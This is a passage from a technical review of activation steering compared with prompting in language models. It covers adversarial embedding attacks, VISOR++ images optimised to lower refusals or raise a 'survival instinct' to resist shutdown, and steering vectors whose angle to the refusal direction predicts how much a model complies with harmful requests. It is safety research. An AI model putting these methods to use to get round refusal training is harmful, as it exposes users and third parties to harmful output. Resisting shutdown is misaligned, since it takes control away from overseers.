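The theorem also applies at any nonzero dose. A steering vector a millionth as long as the activation almost certainly produces a state that no prompt produces, even though it will hardly ever change the model's answer. The lack of an exact match therefore doesn't show that a steered state is unusual. We would also need to know how far the state is from natural activations, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work.

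Other papers have begun to study this distance. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a curved surface to a model's natural activations on questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Ordinary steering in a straight line moved activations far from this surface, while steering along it gave outputs closer to the model's natural ones. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) derives an upper limit on the difference between an attention block's steered and prompted outputs. The limit is zero for a certain set of queries, the vectors that the block compares with earlier tokens. It grows in proportion to a query's distance from that set, up to a fixed maximum.

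*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* also gives direct evidence that text can imitate steering without matching it exactly. Added text that made models answer in German also worked well on new prompts and other models. The imitation was weaker for a vector that suppresses refusals. The models usually avoided typical refusal phrases, but a stricter classifier counted only some of the replies as harmful. Subspace Rerouting, an earlier method, also optimises text towards chosen directions inside a model.

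Mishra and colleagues therefore overstate their result in one sentence, where they write that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt". Their theorems concern only internal states, and in their own copying test different activations produced the same output.

Their practical conclusion is sounder. They argue that success with steering is not evidence that a user could get the same result by prompting, and that safety tests should report steering and prompting results separately. They compared steering with a simple text-only attack on 572 harmful requests, and counted a reply as a success if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a list.

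| Model | No attack | Text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B after latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

Latent adversarial training exposes a model to perturbed activations while it learns. A model trained this way resisted this text attack completely but was still easy to steer. The ordinary model was vulnerable to both, so text attacks can succeed even when no prompt can reproduce the steered activation. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that text attacks may work through a different internal mechanism.

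### How much an embedding controls compared with a token

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) had earlier compared the two kinds of access by measuring how much of a model's output each can control. Fort changed the vectors immediately after the embedding layer, so the paper's "activations" are what this report calls embeddings.

Each experiment began with random tokens as the prompt and another random sequence as the target. Fort optimised the embeddings of the first *a* tokens for up to 300 steps, with no limit on the size of the change, to make the model produce the target. The main measure was t_max, the target length at which the success rate fell to 50%. It grew roughly in proportion to the number of embeddings under the attacker's control:

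t_max = κ × a

Fort calls κ the attack multiplier. A multiplier of 24 means that changing one embedding can determine about 24 output tokens.

| Model | Numbers per embedding | Attack multiplier κ | Input bits per output bit χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
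| Phi-1 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

For Pythia-1.4B, a fit to fewer experiments gave a multiplier of 119.

On Pythia-70M, the effect did not visibly change when up to about 100 unrelated tokens separated the changed embedding from the target. With 2,000 tokens in between, one embedding still controlled about 8 output tokens.

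One perturbation could also work for several prompts, but it controlled fewer tokens for each. On Pythia-1.4B, changing one embedding determined about 124 tokens for a single prompt, 71 for each of two prompts, 34 for each of four and 17 for each of eight. This roughly fits the rule that sharing a perturbation among n prompts divides the target length by n. Steering is an easier task, because a steering vector usually pushes every prompt towards the same behaviour, whereas Fort gave each prompt its own random target.

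Replacing tokens was much less effective than changing embeddings. On Pythia-70M, Fort went through the first tokens of the prompt one by one, tried every vocabulary token at each position and kept the best. Producing one chosen output token took about 12 replacements, and producing four took about 33. The average multiplier was 0.12, about 200 times smaller than for embeddings. Because the search fixed each token before moving on, a better search might need fewer replacements.

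Fort explains the gap by the number of bits an attacker controls. An embedding of 512 numbers with 16 bits each has 8,192 bits, while choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 provides 15.6 bits. If control depended only on bits, a token would be about 525 times weaker than an embedding. The measured ratio was 200, so each bit of a token had about 2.6 times as much effect as a bit of an embedding. Fort attributes this to training, since the model has learned to respond to tokens and not to arbitrary vectors.

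The last column of the table shows how many input bits it took to control one bit of output:

χ = d × p / (κ × log₂ V)

Here d is the number of values in an embedding, p is the number of bits per value and V is the size of the vocabulary. If dimension were the only factor, χ would be the same for every model. It stays between 15 and 25 for the Pythia models. But χ is 49.0 for Phi-1 and 26.8 for Phi-1.5, which have the same size and dimension, so something else, probably their training, must also matter.

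For token replacement on Pythia-70M, χ was about 8. A choice between Yes and No carries one bit, so at this rate it would take about 8 bits of control, roughly half of what one freely chosen token provides. This extrapolation is rough because the smallest target Fort tested was a whole random token, but it fits the earlier finding that changing a single word often flips a small classifier. These figures don't give a distance to the boundary, because Fort didn't limit the size of the changes and left that for future work.

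The conference version, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025), plots all the successful attacks by the number of input and output dimensions they involved. The limit for embedding attacks was close to 20 input bits per output bit. In an example with ordinary text, changing 25 of the 1,024 numbers in the embedding of "A" made a model complete "1 + 2 =" with "turtle", and changing all 1,024 made it recite a 40-token poem.

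Mishra and colleagues found that nearly all the states created by continuous changes have no matching prompt, which helps explain why these changes can do things that text can't. But a prompt can still sometimes produce the same output without reproducing the state. Fort's token replacements forced some of the chosen outputs, though much less efficiently than continuous changes did.

### Images that imitate a steering vector

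Some models accept continuous input from ordinary users. A vision-language model converts an image into vectors and processes them together with the text embeddings. Fort had identified this route as a practical risk. One of the models below takes images of 336 × 336 pixels in three colours, so a user can adjust 338,688 numbers.

Balakrishnan and Phute (2025), in *VISOR++*, used this route to replace steering vectors with images. They first ran a model on a prompt with a plain grey image x₀ and added the steering vector to its activations. They then searched for an image x that produced nearly the same activations without steering, by minimising

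‖h(x, p) − (h(x₀, p) + αv)‖²

where h is the activation at a chosen layer and p is the prompt. They added up this error over several layers and prompts, so that one image would work for many questions.

Optimising an image for one model took about 2,000 steps of PGD with 5 to 10 prompts. Optimising a shared image for two models at once, LLaVA-1.5-7B and IDEFICS2-8B, usually took 5,000 to 10,000 steps. Making these images requires white-box access, but anyone who can upload one can use it.

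They tested refusing requests, resisting shutdown or similar commands ("survival instinct"), and agreeing with users' false claims (sycophancy). Each test question had two answers, one that showed the behaviour and one that didn't. The score was the first answer's share of their combined probability, averaged over the questions. For a single question, this share equals 1 / (1 + e^−f), where f is the margin between the two answers, so the test measures the kind of decision discussed here. Each cell in the table gives the result for LLaVA first, then IDEFICS2.

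| Behaviour and aim | No steering | Written instruction | Steering vector | Image for one model | Shared image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, lower | 0.64 / 0.52 | 0.70 / 0.57 | 0.33 / 0.30 | 0.42 / 0.23 | 0.35 / 0.29 |
| Refusal, raise | 0.64 / 0.52 | 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.93 / 0.82 | 0.83 / 0.94 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Survival instinct, lower | 0.52 / 0.46 | 0.50 / 0.42 | 0.41 / 0.31 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.37 / 0.37 |
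| Survival instinct, raise | 0.52 / 0.46 | 0.61 / 0.65 | 0.61 / 0.63 | 0.60 / 0.68 | 0.58 / 0.63 |
| Sycophancy, lower | 0.69 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.76 | 0.39 / 0.37 | 0.39 / 0.39 | 0.62 / 0.58 |
| Sycophancy, raise | 0.69 / 0.76 | 0.68 / 0.74 | 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.76 |

The images designed for one model did at least as well as the steering vector in half of the 12 comparisons. The shared images were nearly as effective except at lowering sycophancy, where the optimisation had not converged after 20,000 steps. On MMLU, the shared images changed accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points compared with a random image.

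Balakrishnan and Phute conclude that images work much better than written instructions. This is true for lowering a behaviour, where the instructions did little and even increased refusals, but for raising refusal and survival instinct, the instruction beat the shared image in three of four cases. They optimised the images over thousands of steps but took the instructions from earlier work, so the comparison doesn't show how well optimised text could work.

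The scores show that an image can shift decisions about as far as a steering vector, but they don't measure how closely the activations matched. The theorem by Mishra and colleagues covers only text, so it doesn't rule out an exact match using an image. The images are not minimal perturbations, because the search could set every pixel to any value. A DeepFool search over the pixels could estimate the smallest change to an image that would flip an answer.

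The shared images had little effect on models they were not optimised on. Balakrishnan and Phute tested on seven other models the images designed to lower each behaviour, and compared them with a random image. On the four models with public weights, the scores changed by between −0.053 and +0.022. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no change on two behaviours and a drop of 0.016 on the third. GPT-4 Turbo had the largest drops, 0.076 for survival instinct and 0.070 for sycophancy. The sycophancy test had only 50 questions, so that drop amounts to three or four answers.

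## Strength, reliability and side effects of prompts and steering

Minimal embedding changes, word changes, written instructions and steering vectors can all change a model's answer from Yes to No. They differ in who can use them and in how the reply continues after its first word.

| | Minimal embedding change | Word change | Instruction prompt | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Weights and gradients | Text input; scores or gradients help the search | Text input | Activations while the model runs; some vectors also need gradients |
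| What changes | Embeddings of the prompt's tokens | A few words of the prompt | Text added to the prompt | Activations at one or more layers |
| One prompt or many | One, except for universal versions | Usually one | Many | Usually many |
| Effect during a long reply | Stays in the context, but aims at a single answer | Stays in the context, but aims at a single answer | Stays in the context and varies from token to token | Continues for as long as the vector is added |
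| Visible to a reader | No | Yes, though it may pass for ordinary wording | Yes, unless the operator hides the prompt | Only through the reply |

The published comparisons of prompting and steering use instruction prompts, such as "Be critical of every film", which aren't minimal in any sense. They measure how well each method produces a behaviour and how much else it changes, but not which method reaches the decision boundary with the smaller perturbation. No study seems to have compared a DeepFool perturbation with a steering vector on the same model and task.

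### Steering against written instructions

AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether a method can make a model work a given concept into its answers to ordinary requests. A language model grades each reply from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the request. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a reply with a 0 on any of them scores 0. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5.

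On Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts each, instruction prompts scored 0.731 and 1.075, while difference-in-means vectors scored 0.178 and 0.322. Vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, did worse, at 0.151 and 0.191. ReFT-r1, which trains its vector on example replies, was the best simple steering method in the original benchmark, at 0.509 and 0.630.

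*Steer Like the LLM* offers a partial explanation for this gap. The researchers had a model write a reply under an instruction, then ran the model on that same reply with and without the instruction in the prompt. The difference between the two activations at each token shows what the instruction changed there. When they told Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, the change at layer 16 was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at the same strength to every token.

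They therefore built a steering method whose strength depends on the token:

h + α × λ(h) × v, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

As before, h is the activation, v the steering vector and α the dose; w is a list of weights and b a number. If w·h + b is 2 at one token and −0.5 at the next, the first token gets the vector at twice the dose and the second gets none. Training adjusts v, w and b to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones, using only replies in which the instruction worked.

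The table compares this method with a constant vector trained towards the same goal. The last three columns give scores out of 100 for how strongly the replies showed a chosen personality trait, averaged over three traits. For these columns, the researchers set each dose so that the replies were as coherent as those from prompting.

| Method | AxBench, Gemma-2-2B | AxBench, Gemma-2-9B | Traits, Llama-3.2-3B | Traits, Llama-3.1-8B | Traits, Qwen2.5-7B |
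|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference-in-means, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Token-specific, one layer | 0.367 | 0.900 | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vector, all layers | 0.783 | 1.053 | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-specific, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

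With single-layer steering, token-specific strength raised the trait scores by 9 to 25 points, but they stayed 11 to 25 points below those from prompting. Steering at every layer closed the gap, even with constant vectors, and adding token-specific strength then changed the scores by between −3 and +5 points. Prompts' uneven effect across tokens therefore explains only part of the gap. Learning from prompted activations and acting at every layer seem to matter at least as much.

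One reason may be that later layers can correct a badly distributed push. When the researchers added a steering vector at a single layer, the activations at that layer were further from the prompted activations than unsteered ones were, but a few layers later they were closer.

The method that beat prompting on AxBench did so because the concept was more prominent in its replies, but on Gemma-2-2B those replies were noticeably less relevant to the request.

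Prompting also did better on instructions about format, such as to write a given number of sections. Across four models, instruction prompts succeeded 62% to 86% of the time. The token-specific method at all layers, trained this time to make the desired replies more probable, succeeded 61% to 72% of the time and did worse than prompting on three of the four models. Five of the 12 kinds of instruction contain a detail such as the number of sections, and a vector made for the general kind of instruction can't encode that detail.

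Combining prompting and steering worked best. Adding a single-layer, token-specific vector to the instruction raised success by 7 to 24 points over the instruction alone, but the replies lost up to 6 points of coherence on a 100-point scale.

### Adding examples and steering together

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula for the combined effect of a prompt and a steering vector that push towards the same answer. The prompts contain examples of a behaviour instead of an instruction to adopt it.

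The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds of a hypothesis by the strength of the evidence. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Bigelow and colleagues treat the model as if it were weighing two hypotheses, that it should show the behaviour or that it shouldn't. Each example in the prompt is evidence for the first. Steering changes the prior odds, because it pushes the same way whatever the prompt contains. The result is

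log-odds = b + aα + γN^s

Here b is the starting value, α is the dose, N is the number of examples, and a and γ set how much the dose and the number of examples count. The exponent s is below 1 because each further example adds less than the one before.

If a question has only two possible answers, these log-odds are the margin f, the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. The formula therefore predicts that a steering vector adds the same amount to the margin whether the prompt contains no examples or a hundred. In the angle formula, this means that the slope along the vector stays constant.

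Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the decision changes:

N* = [−(aα + b) / γ]^(1/s)

Suppose b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and s = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 36 examples. A steering dose of 1 reduces this to 16, and a dose of 2 reduces it to 4.

The effects of the two methods add in log-odds but not in probability, so a small increase in either can change the probability a lot near the boundary. With the same numbers, nine examples alone give the behaviour a probability of 5%, and a dose of 1 alone gives 2%. Together they give 27%, and raising the dose to 2 with the same nine examples gives 73%.

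Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with five sets of 1,000 questions about personas the model normally avoids, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. Each question asked whether the model would say a given statement, and the answer that fit the persona was Yes for half of the questions and No for the other half. The researchers put up to 128 answered questions in the prompt and steered the model with difference-in-means vectors at various doses. They fitted the formula's constants on some doses and predicted the model's behaviour at the others. The predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98, and the correlation for the number of examples needed to change the decision was 0.97.

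The fit is very close, but it is to averages over many questions, so it doesn't show that the formula predicts the margin of any single prompt. The held-out doses also came from the same range as the fitted ones, so they mainly tested interpolation. Steering changed the log-odds roughly in proportion to the dose between −3 and 3 for the three harmful personas, such as the narcissist, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilist ones. When the dose was too large, this relationship no longer held. Phi-4-mini, one of the models tested, showed no clear response to the vectors.

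The good fit also supports the additive formula more strongly than it supports the Bayesian interpretation. A margin that happened to be nearly linear along the steering vector would produce the same formula, even if nothing inside the model resembled a belief.

### Steering when the question is reworded

Researchers compute a steering vector from one set of prompts, but users type different ones. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, tested how well the vectors work when prompts are reworded. They used six sets of Yes-or-No questions about a model's character, such as its conscientiousness, and five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. For each set, they built vectors from 800 questions and tested them on another 100.

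They compared four ways of making the vector: difference-in-means, a probe, principal component analysis (which finds the direction in which the activations vary most) and ODESteer (which recomputes the direction as the activation moves). They then held the vector fixed and used three word-changing attacks to search for a rewording of each question that made the steered model less likely to give the target answer. The attacks were TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack, which takes its replacements from a language model that fills in blanks. The search stopped when the probability of the target answer fell below 0.3, and each rewording had to pass a similarity check.

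Le and Le's main measure is directional robustness, the share of questions on which steering moves the margin the intended way. They calculated it only for questions where the steered model gave the target answer a probability above 0.3 before the attack. The largest drop was from 74% to 10%, for vectors from principal component analysis on Qwen3-14B. That is 64 percentage points, though the abstract says "up to 64%". In other cases the share did not change, often because the vector had helped on only about half of the questions before the attack.

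A second measure is how often rewording reduced the vector's effect on the margin. On three of the question sets, this happened for 45% to 98% of questions on Llama-3.2-3B and for 63% to 94% on Qwen3-14B. On Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, the range was 50% to 70%. If rewording changed the effect at random, the effect would shrink about half the time, so the evidence of weakening on Qwen3-30B is slight. Le and Le's statement that steering weakens on nearly every input holds in only some of their settings.

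They also report that the attacks cut the probability of the target answer to about 0.25 or less in most settings. Much of this fall probably has little to do with steering. On the conscientiousness questions, Qwen3-14B gave the target answer a probability of 0.81 without steering and 0.87 with a difference-in-means vector. After the attack, the steered probability was 0.21. The vector had added only 0.06, so most of the fall must have come from overturning the model's own preference. The results tables give the unsteered model's probability only for the original questions, so it is hard to separate this effect from any weakening of the steering. Some rewordings may also have changed the question's meaning, as similar attacks did with film reviews.

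The choice of layer for steering was also unstable. Le and Le chose the layer with LayerNavigator, a method that scores each layer by how clearly the two groups of activations separate and how consistently the individual pairs point the same way. They then reworded the 800 training questions and ran LayerNavigator again. The abstract gives the largest shift as 17 layers, but the paper's table lists average shifts of 20 layers for principal component analysis on Qwen3-30B. Other shifts were under one layer. In most cases, the new choice was also further from the layer that worked best when the researchers tested every layer.

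Building the vectors from reworded questions restored part of the effect of difference-in-means and principal component analysis on the larger models, mostly without weakening them on the original questions. It hardly improved ODESteer. LayerNavigator often failed to find the layer where the new vectors worked best, so a developer who relied on it would lose some of the benefit.

These attacks search for harmful rewordings, so the results are close to the worst case. They don't measure how often an ordinary typing error would stop a steering vector from working.

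### Side effects

AxBench checks for unwanted changes only in fluency and relevance. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced a broader set of tests called SteerScope. It covers 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Eleven of its 15 measures concern side effects, including changes in knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness, resistance to harmful requests and needless refusals. The researchers average the losses on these eleven measures into one score. A score of 0.10 means that the measures worsened by an average of 10% of their possible range.

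No activation steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. The all-layer token-specific method from *Steer Like the LLM* raised the concept grade by 1.20 points out of 2 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12 respectively. Methods that train their vectors generally did better than those that compute them from averages, such as difference-in-means.

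The next table gives more detail for Gemma-2-2B. The figures are changes on a scale from 0 to 2, except in the last column, which shows how much of the gain in the overall AxBench-style score remained in the other languages (Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish).

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Relevance lost, other languages | Overall gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
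| Prompt tailored to each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 100% |
| Fixed prompt template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 98% |
| Token-specific steering, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 92% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 66% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 46% |

Difference-in-means steering had about a third of the tailored prompt's effect but reduced relevance more than twice as much. In other languages, the steering's effect on the concept was almost unchanged, but its damage to relevance and fluency more than doubled. A developer who checked only whether the concept appeared would miss the extra damage.

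The wording of the prompt also matters. Tailored prompts written by a language model expressed the concept more strongly than the fixed template and caused about a third as much relevance loss. The claim that prompting beats steering therefore depends partly on the quality of the prompts.

Steering still had some advantages over prompting. Token-specific steering had a stronger effect than either kind of prompt, and a developer can smoothly adjust the strength of a steering vector. The average also weights all eleven measures equally, so someone who cared mainly about one of them could rank the methods differently. Difference-in-means reached much of its full effect with only a few training examples, while the token-specific method needed more.

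Side effects generally grew with the dose, but at low doses some vectors improved measures they were not meant to affect. Reversing these vectors removed or reversed the improvement. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the concepts overlap inside the model, because general damage from a small disturbance would not depend on the vector's sign.

A steering vector can accidentally disturb a model's safety training. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as openness, sycophancy or self-awareness, none of which is directly about refusing requests. Steering alone usually changed the share of harmful requests the models complied with by less than 15 percentage points. When the researchers combined steering with simple attempts to get round the safety training, some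 vectors raised the share by up to 57 points and others lowered it by up to 50.

The name of a trait was a poor guide to whether its vector would make a model comply more or less often. The angle between the vector and the model's refusal direction predicted this much better. Li and colleagues computed the refusal direction as the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests. In one set of tests, the cosine of the angle had a correlation of between −0.92 and −0.95 with the effect on compliance on five of the six models, meaning that vectors pointing away from refusal made those models comply more often. The smallest model showed no such relationship.

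Removing a vector's component along the refusal direction consistently reduced its effect on safety. This experiment is stronger evidence than the correlations because it changes the suspected cause directly. It also suggests that computing a review-judging vector's cosine with the refusal direction before using it would be an easy precaution.

### Whether a smaller change does less damage

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* that changes of the same length can do different amounts of harm, depending on their direction. If so, the DeepFool step, which is the shortest that changes a decision, may not be the safest, even if side effects grow with the size of the change.

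They define collateral damage through the other features that a model represents as directions in its activations. A change r shifts the activation by u·r along a feature u. The collateral damage is the average of (u·r)² over all features except the target, which can be written as

damage = r·(Σr)

where Σ is a matrix that records how much a change in each direction counts. If the features point evenly in all directions, the damage is proportional to the squared length of r, and the shortest step is the least harmful. If many features cluster around one direction, a short step along it can disturb all of them.

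Their definition can be combined with the flat boundary from the DeepFool formula. Among all changes that satisfy g·r = −f, the one with the least damage is

r = −f × Σ⁻¹g / (g·Σ⁻¹g)

In the toy model with a margin of 2 and slopes of 3 and 4, suppose a change in the second number does nine times as much damage as an equal change in the first. The DeepFool step found earlier, (−0.24, −0.32), is 0.40 long and does 0.98 units of damage. The least damaging step that also reaches the decision boundary, about (−0.56, −0.08), is 0.56 long and does 0.37 units of damage, which makes it 41% longer but 62% less damaging.

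COAST, a method by Nguyen and colleagues, solves a related problem. It finds the least damaging activation that keeps the original length and has a chosen cosine with the steering direction. Nobody has a full list of a model's features, so they estimate Σ by running the model on general text and averaging the products of every pair of activation entries. The method then treats changes along directions in which activations are usually large as more damaging.

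On Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation between average collateral damage and accuracy was below −0.9 across six benchmarks. This supports the measure, but stronger steering could increase the damage, the length of the change and the loss of accuracy together. The comparisons between methods are more useful. On Gemma-2-9B, ordinary vector addition reduced performance by 10% to 20% when it was strong enough to succeed 30% to 40% of the time. A method that only rotates the activation within a fixed plane preserved performance but succeeded less than 10% of the time. COAST's accuracy was up to 20% higher than that of ordinary vector addition at the same success rate. COAST also steered more successfully than the equivalent method that treats all directions alike, which suggests that the weighting helps.

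The estimate of Σ describes which activations are common, and later layers may still ignore some common directions or be very sensitive to rare ones. Another way to measure a change is by its effect on the model's output. *The information geometry of large language models* describes the necessary tool, the output Fisher matrix:

H = Wᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) W

Here W is the unembedding matrix and p is the vector of next-token probabilities. For a small change r to the final activation, half of r·(Hr) approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token distributions before and after the change. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) also gives the corresponding matrix for an earlier layer, G = JᵀHJ, where J contains the derivatives of the final activation with respect to that layer's activation.

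*FishBack* (2026) applies this idea to steering. At the output, its best direction has the form H⁻¹β, where β is the direction of the target concept. Steering this way tends to change the concept without changing the rest of the distribution. At an earlier layer, G has to replace H, because the layers in between stretch some directions and shrink others.

This measure can't distinguish between ways of flipping an answer if Yes and No are the only tokens with any probability, because the margin then determines the whole distribution and every step to the boundary changes it equally. Steps can differ only when the model gives some probability to other tokens or when the change affects later parts of the reply. H and G describe a single next-token distribution, so they don't capture those later effects unless they are also computed at later positions.

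Adding the margin's gradient, which is easy to do, would turn both approaches into DeepFool-like methods. A direct test would flip the same decisions with the plain DeepFool step, with a step weighted by Σ or G, and with an ordinary steering vector, then compare the losses on SteerScope's eleven measures. No published study appears to have run this test.
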